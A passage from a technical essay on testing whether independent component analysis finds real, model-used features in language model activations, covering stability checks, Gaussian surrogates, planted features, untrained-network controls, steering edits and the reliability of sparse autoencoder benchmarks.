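A component that fails to reappear may still be real. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar suggest that each run of ICA may return only some of the components it could find. Superposition would make this worse. If a layer represents 7,680 features and each fit finds a random 768 of them, only about one in ten of the first fit's components will reappear in a second, although all of them are real. Fitting ICA to many samples and looking for components that recur in at least a few of them would partly solve this.

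No published study seems to have applied ICASSO or this significance test to language model activations. The nearest evidence is from Musil and Mareček, who compared two runs on the same word embeddings but gave no numbers. Nobody has reported how many of Liu and Han's components reappear when ICA is refit. They released their code and fitted components, so anyone could fit a second sample and count the matches.

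### Gaussian surrogates

Random directions are too weak a baseline for ICA, because ICA selects its directions by optimisation. In 1,000 tokens of pure Gaussian noise with 256 dimensions, the excess kurtosis of a random direction has a standard error of about 0.15, so even the best of 1,000 random directions would rarely exceed 1. But a direction that points at a single token has an excess kurtosis of about 64. Grozavescu and Girolami measured 88 in a similar experiment, also with 256 dimensions.

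A fair baseline runs the same search on data without features. One computes the mean and covariance of the real activations, draws n Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance, and applies the same rescaling, whitening and FastICA search to them. The rescaling matters because it can make Gaussian data non-Gaussian if a few directions account for most of a vector's length. One records how far the least Gaussian component is from a Gaussian, and repeats this for 19 such surrogate datasets. A real component that is further from a Gaussian than all 19 is significant at the 5% level, because the real data would rank first out of 20 only one time in 20 if they were no different from the surrogates.

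Real activations from different tokens depend on one another, and some are unusually long after whitening. Gaussian surrogates lack both properties, neither of which has anything to do with shared features. A stricter surrogate keeps both by applying a different random rotation to each document's whitened activations. This preserves every length and every angle within a document but removes any direction that documents have in common. A component that merely separates one document from the rest would then have equally strong counterparts in the surrogates.

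If a window has at most m + 1 tokens, whitening gives the surrogates the same shape as the real text, so no component can pass this control by being less Gaussian than the surrogates.

### Held-out tokens

A simpler control is to measure a component's kurtosis on held-out documents, using the stored mean, whitening and rotation. If the activations are otherwise Gaussian, the kurtosis of a spike artefact falls to about zero. Random directions are a fair baseline here because neither they nor the component were chosen using the held-out tokens. Their kurtosis shows how much comes from activation vectors with large norms alone.

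A low value on held-out tokens is less informative for very rare features. A feature active at one token in 100,000 would appear about twice in 200,000 held-out tokens, and might not appear at all. A component for a fictional character would also have a low value if the character appears in no other document.

### Planted features and failed searches

All the controls so far test the components that ICA returned. To learn what it missed, one can add an artificial feature of known strength to the real activations, along a random direction and at a random 1% of tokens, then repeat the whole analysis. If the feature accounts for a share λ of the variance along its direction in whitened coordinates, and the rest is nearly Gaussian, the excess kurtosis along that direction is about 95λ². This is about 24 for λ = 0.5 but only 0.95 for λ = 0.1. Varying λ shows how strong a feature must be for ICA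 to find it reliably.

In September 2026, Grozavescu and Girolami showed that splitting the sample can reveal that a search has failed without fixing it. They planted a direction with an excess kurtosis of about −0.23 in 16-dimensional data, then added up to 240 dimensions of pure noise, which removed no information about the signal. They searched one part of the data for the direction with the lowest kurtosis and used the other part to choose among the candidates.

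As the number of noise dimensions grew, the chosen directions became nearly perpendicular to the planted one, and their kurtosis on held-out data stayed near zero. With 800 validation samples, noise could make a false candidate look better than the true direction. With 12,800, validation ranked the true direction above the selected candidate, but the true direction was never among the search's candidates. Doubling the number of samples had little effect on the unrestricted search but improved a search restricted to the known signal space.

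Another of their experiments suggests how much data the unrestricted search would need. The lowest excess kurtosis they could find in pure noise was about −6.36√(m/n). For this to be closer to zero than −0.23, n must be at least about 770m, or roughly 197,000 samples for m = 256. This extrapolates beyond their largest noise experiment, which used 25,600 samples. The estimate is for a search for low kurtosis, so it does not apply to rare features, though the same problem can arise for them. Comparing two halves of a corpus will not recover a feature that ICA finds in neither half.

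### Instability of sparse autoencoders

Like ICA, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) give results that depend on the random start. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random initialisation. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across seeds. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features at each token.

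Song, Muhamed and colleagues later reported a more encouraging result in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025). They matched the features of separately trained SAEs one to one and found an average similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. This is compatible with the earlier result because an average can be high even if many features have no close match, and because the two studies used different SAEs.

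Nobody has published the corresponding figure for ICA, so we can't conclude that it is more stable. Its strongest components are probably quite stable, while its nearly Gaussian ones probably change with every start. With either method, a feature that one run misses may still be real. Paulo and Belrose see an SAE's features as a useful decomposition of the activations, not a complete list of what the model uses.

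### An illustrative protocol

The following protocol combines these tests for one layer of GPT-2 Small with m = 768. It uses 2.2 million tokens from about 22,000 documents, split by document into two halves of one million tokens each and a held-out set of 200,000. The thresholds are illustrative, and nobody has validated them on language models.

| Test | Data | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random starts | First half | Stability index of at least 0.9, with a match in at least nine runs |
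| New documents | Second half, also with ten starts | One-to-one match with an absolute cosine of at least 0.9 |
| Surrogates | 19 copies of the first half, with each document rotated at random | In a single run, further from Gaussian than every surrogate component |
| Held-out kurtosis | 200,000 held-out tokens | At least half the value in the first half, and higher than for all of 1,000 random directions |
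| Smaller m | First half, with m = 384 | None; record whether the component survives |
| Planted features | Both halves, with 25 planted directions at each of four strengths | At least 20 of the 25 pass the tests above |

A cosine of 0.9 is far above the chance level of 0.13 and means that the two components share 81% of their variance. The smaller m has no pass criterion because PCA may discard a real but rare feature. The held-out criterion is meant for rare features with positive kurtosis, so a common feature with two distinct levels would need a different measure, such as log cosh.

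How to interpret a missing component depends on how many planted features pass. If at least 20 of 25 pass at λ = 0.5 but only three pass at λ = 0.1, the protocol can detect strong features in that layer but misses most weak ones. Finding no component for a weak feature is then not evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

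## How can one tell whether a stable component is a feature the model uses?

Stability alone doesn't show that the model uses a component. The word "after" is about equally common in any large collection of English text, so a component for it could reappear in every sample whatever the network does with the word. To show that the model uses a stable component, one needs evidence for further claims. The table lists three, from weakest to strongest.

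| Claim | Test | Control | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label predicts new activations | Write prompts that fit the label and measure the scores | Matched prompts that do not fit it | The label may fit only the highest scores |
| The component carries information about a concept | Predict the concept in new texts from the score | Random directions and shuffled concept labels | The model may not use the information |
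| Changing the component changes the output as the label implies | Change the score and compare the outputs | Equally large changes along random directions | The change may be unlike anything in normal activations |

### Testing a label

Annotators usually label a component from its highest-scoring tokens, which may not be typical. If a component is active on 3,000 of a million tokens, its top 20 examples are less than 1% of those 3,000. Middling scores can have causes other than the feature behind the highest scores. In the earlier model of a layer with ten features per dimension, the matching feature is active on about 98% of the tokens where its component scores 4, but on only about 5% of those where the component scores 2.

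To test a component's label, one can draw tokens at random from several ranges of scores, hide the scores, and have someone judge whether the label fits each token. One should also collect tokens that fit the label and count how many score highly. Liu and Han's annotators examined examples with moderate, near-zero and opposite-sign scores, but only when a pattern was ambiguous.

Matched prompts help identify which property of the examples a component responds to. Liu and Han's citation component scored −16.0 at the end of a formatted reference to the paper "Attention is all you need", but 0.1 in an ordinary sentence that mentioned the same lead author, year and title. The component therefore seems to respond to the format of a reference, not to research as a subject.

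Labels based on top examples can also be too narrow. The public label of one SAE feature in GPT-2 Small describes numbers and symbols in mathematics and programming, but Liu and Han found that the feature also responds to repetitive text outside code. A neuron's apparent meaning can also change with the dataset, as shown in earlier work cited in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026). Some of the test prompts should therefore come from a different kind of text than the examples used to write the label.

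Another control is to swap labels between components. A vague label such as "common nouns" may predict high scores for many components, so a label is informative only if it predicts its own component's scores better than those of other components.

### Good labels in untrained networks

Even an accurate label may describe the text and not anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by fitting SAEs to language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

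- the trained model;
- the model at its initial weights, before any training;
- a model with every weight matrix, including the token embeddings, replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- a control in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens. Each SAE had 64 times as many directions as the activation had dimensions, and 32 of them were active at each token. For 100 random features per SAE, a language model wrote an explanation from examples. It then read texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the marked tokens activate the feature. They measured its success by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

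In the largest model, the results for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control performed close to chance. The trained and randomised versions differed more in smaller models, and Heap and colleagues note that earlier work on one-layer transformers found a clear difference between trained and random weights.

The control suggests that an SAE can find features for single words in the other randomised networks because a token always enters them as the same vector, and random layers do not erase it. For example, one feature of an untrained model responded to "trainers".

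Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and randomised models in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, whereas features of randomised models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that a high average explanation score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something from trained models, not that SAEs learn nothing from them.

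ICA probably has the same problem. If an untrained layer only multiplied its input by an invertible matrix M, the mixture x = As would become Mx = (MA)s. The sources would be the same, so ICA would find the same scores before and after the layer. Real layers also contain attention and nonlinear steps, but with random weights these don't necessarily destroy the pattern.

Suppose each of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary has its own random vector in 768 dimensions, and that token frequencies follow Zipf's law, so that the token of rank r has frequency proportional to 1/r. By a rough calculation, each of the roughly 130 most common tokens could then account for at least half the variance of a component. The component for the 100th most common token would have an excess kurtosis of about 360, higher than any in Liu and Han's audit. It would probably also pass the stability tests, because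 the frequencies of common words hardly change between samples.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clearer difference between trained and untrained models, using a method for finding features in the model's raw dimensions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, three trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84, while randomly initialised versions scored between 0.60 and 0.68. An unsupervised search of the random models produced one candidate feature in 600 attempts, and the words that activated it had nothing obvious in common.

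The later study seems to have used a stricter standard, which would make the two results compatible. It required a feature's tokens to be related in meaning, and related words have unrelated vectors when embeddings are random. ICA components for whole categories, such as finance, are therefore better evidence of learning than components for single words.

No published study seems to have run the untrained-network control with ICA. One could fit ICA to activations on the same tokens in a trained and an untrained copy of a model, then correlate the component scores. If a component from the trained model has a close match in the untrained copy, the component's existence is not evidence of learning, although the trained model may still use it. A third copy, with trained embeddings but random layers, would show which components the embeddings alone can explain.

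### Information the model may not use

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from activations. If a probe can tell sports articles from other news using only one component's score, that component carries information about sport. The component should be chosen on one set of articles and tested on another, because the best of 1,536 component sides can look accurate by chance. The component is not special if random directions work just as well, and the test is flawed if the probe does as well with shuffled concept labels.

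Probes can still mislead in two ways. A component that responds only to the word "match" might predict sports articles well without representing sport. More importantly, the activation may contain information that has no effect on the model's output. The untrained networks are an extreme case, since a probe could read the current word from their activations even though they have not learned to use it. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that researchers need to be careful about what they infer from the mere presence of information in a network.

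### Reading and writing directions

Testing whether the model uses a component requires changing it, and the right direction for this is usually not the one that gives the score. Let x be a centred activation. Liu and Han compute a component's score with a reading direction r, so that s = rᵀx, and reconstruct the activation with writing directions d:

x = Σ sⱼdⱼ.

This is exact when ICA keeps all the dimensions. Each reading direction has an inner product of one with its own writing direction and zero with all the others.

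Two features in a plane might have directions a = (1, 0) and b = (1/2, √3/2), 60 degrees apart. To measure the first without interference from the second, the reading direction must be perpendicular to b, which gives r = (1, −1/√3), 30 degrees from a. Adding a to the activation raises the first feature's score by 1 and leaves the second's unchanged. Adding r raises the first score by 4/3 but also lowers the second by 2/3, so any effect on the output could be due to either change.

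The same distinction applies to SAEs, where Jørgensen and Hansen describe the encoder as detecting a feature and the decoder as generating it. They therefore treat the decoder's directions as the feature directions, citing Haufe and colleagues (2014), who showed that a direction that detects a signal may also reflect other things, such as noise it has to cancel.

In ICA, the two directions are related by

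d = Cr,

where C is the covariance matrix of the activations. They coincide, apart from length, only if r is an eigenvector of C, and they can be far apart because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If a component has equal whitened weight on two principal components with variances of 100 and 1, its reading and writing directions are about 79 degrees apart.

One should therefore edit along the writing direction. Liu and Han fit ICA to activations of length one, so changing a score from s to s′ in the original activation x means replacing it with

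x′ = x + ‖x‖(s′ − s)d.

This adds only the change and leaves everything else in place, including any dimensions that ICA discarded. Jørgensen and Hansen take a similar precaution with SAEs by adding the reconstruction error back after each edit.

Because of superposition, an edit that changes only one component's score may still change several features. The edit moves the activations along the component's writing direction, which is proportional to the average of the activations weighted by that score. If several features contribute to the score, the writing direction contains part of each of their directions.

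### Removing and changing a component

A label usually describes when a component is active, but not how it should affect the output. One therefore has to predict the effect of an edit before making it. For example, if a component represents the financial sense of "bank", removing it while the model completes "She went to the bank to" should make "deposit" less likely, while the probability of a word such as "fish" should fall less or even rise.

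The natural way to remove a component is to set its score to zero, the average over the corpus. This works well for an on/off feature that is on at 1% of tokens, because its score is about 9.9 when on and −0.1 when off, so zero is close to the off value. For a feature that is on at half of all tokens, the two scores are +1 and −1. Zero never occurs, so it is better to switch the score from one value to the other.

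Any large enough edit to the activations changes the output, so one needs to compare editing the component with random edits of the same size at the same tokens. Random directions drawn uniformly are a poor comparison because they lie mostly along dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. A fairer control starts from a random direction in whitened space, converts it to a writing direction as for a component, and rescales the edit to the same length. If editing the component produces more of the predicted effect than each of 99 such random edits, the result is significant at the 1% level. Editing the component should also have little effect on unrelated predictions.

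Removing a component and adding it give somewhat different evidence about whether the model uses it. If removing it at tokens where it is naturally active has the predicted effect, the model was probably using it there. But removal can have no effect even when the model uses the component, because other components carry the same information. If adding a component makes the model write about finance, the component can cause such text, but the model may normally produce it in another way. Adding it very strongly may also create activations that never occur in practice.

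A steering test may also fail because the feature is mislabelled. Jørgensen and Hansen retested SAEs on AxBench, a benchmark on which they had steered models worse than simple baselines. They labelled SAE features by how well their activity predicted the topic tags on Stack Exchange posts. They then set each selected feature's activation to a range of values while the model answered 20 instructions, and GPT-4o rated how well the answers included the topic. With these labels, steering was almost as good as a reference method that fine-tunes the model, though still worse than prompting. They also filtered features by a score meant to predict steering ability, but report that many features selected by interpretability alone still had the effect their labels implied.

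ICA has no comparable result.

### Unreliable benchmarks

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit that Liu and Han cite, found their perturbation test, TPP, unreliable for SAEs. In it, David Chanin tested six measures from SAEBench, the collection that Liu and Han used. He first ran each measure five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The table shows how far apart the scores from two single runs must be before the difference is reliable.

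| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Standard sparse probing, five features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Standard sparse probing, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 features removed | 0.345 | 0.039 |

When TPP removed 50 or more features, its scores also fell as the SAEs trained, so a less trained SAE would score higher than a better trained one. Chanin then trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features. At the standard setting of ten features removed, the TPP score had a correlation of −0.03 with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. He recommends against using TPP or a related measure called spurious correlation removal. At larger settings, that measure gave better SAEs lower scores.

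ICA's lead over SAEs in TPP is therefore very weak evidence that its components are better. ICA led when a small or moderate number of features were removed, and in Chanin's tests repeated runs varied most when few were removed.

Liu and Han's sparse probing results are more credible. In Chanin's tests on artificial data, probing accuracy usually increased with the quality of the SAE, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 in most settings. But accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their average cosine similarity with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. So two methods can have nearly equal probing scores but find quite different directions. Chanin tested only SAEs, so these correlations may not hold for ICA.

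Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) raise a deeper doubt about such comparisons in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with either the encoder's or the decoder's directions fixed at random values, and a milder version in which each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These baselines performed nearly as well as ordinary SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

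| Measure | SAEs with random parts | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The directions in the milder baseline are only partly random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that point, which is higher than the typical cosine of about 0.43 between an ICA component and its nearest SAE direction. Results from the baselines with fully fixed directions are harder to dismiss, although the rest of the SAE could still learn.

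If partly random SAEs can do this well, matching an ordinary SAE does not show that ICA has found the model's features. The equivalent baseline for ICA would be a random rotation of the whitened activations, with the same number of components and no search for non-Gaussian directions. Liu and Han's comparison with PCA is a partial substitute for this baseline, since PCA is one particular rotation.

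### Models with known features

One can compare components directly with the true features when the data is artificial. Korznikov and colleagues built such data from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active in each sample. When all features were equally common, three of four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while a TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When the frequencies varied widely, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common features. ICA could recover at most 100 features from this 100-dimensional data, or about 3%.

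*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides more realistic artificial data, which Chanin also used for his audit. It has 16,384 features, many of them arranged in trees so that a feature can be active only when its parent is. French articles depend on French text in the same way, so the data would be a good test of how much ICA's results worsen when its independence assumption fails. The main studies with known features have so far tested SAEs, apart from the small experiments on overcomplete ICA described earlier.

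In trained toy models, the true features are known, but the network learns its own way of arranging them. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of networks, differing only in their random initialization, to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. With 32 neurons, both networks represented nearly all the features but distributed them differently over their neurons. SAE features matched the true features better than neurons did, and with 16 or 32 neurons they also matched much better between the two networks than neurons did. One could compare ICA components between networks in the same way, using their scores on the same inputs.

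Board games are closer to a real task because the board position is known but the model's representation of it is not. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. They suggest that the results may differ from those for language because useful concepts in chess need not be rare.

None of these data sets shows exactly which variables a network computes with. Those variables are known if one sets a network's weights by hand so that it carries out a known procedure. Suppose such a network adds two numbers digit by digit, and one direction represents whether to carry a one. If a component matches that direction, changing its score from "no carry" to "carry" should raise the next digit by exactly one. This prediction is more precise than any that a label for a language model's component provides.

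This example would also be hard for ICA. The network needs the carry to add correctly, but two random digits add up to ten or more 45% of the time, and ICA tends to miss two-level features that are this common.
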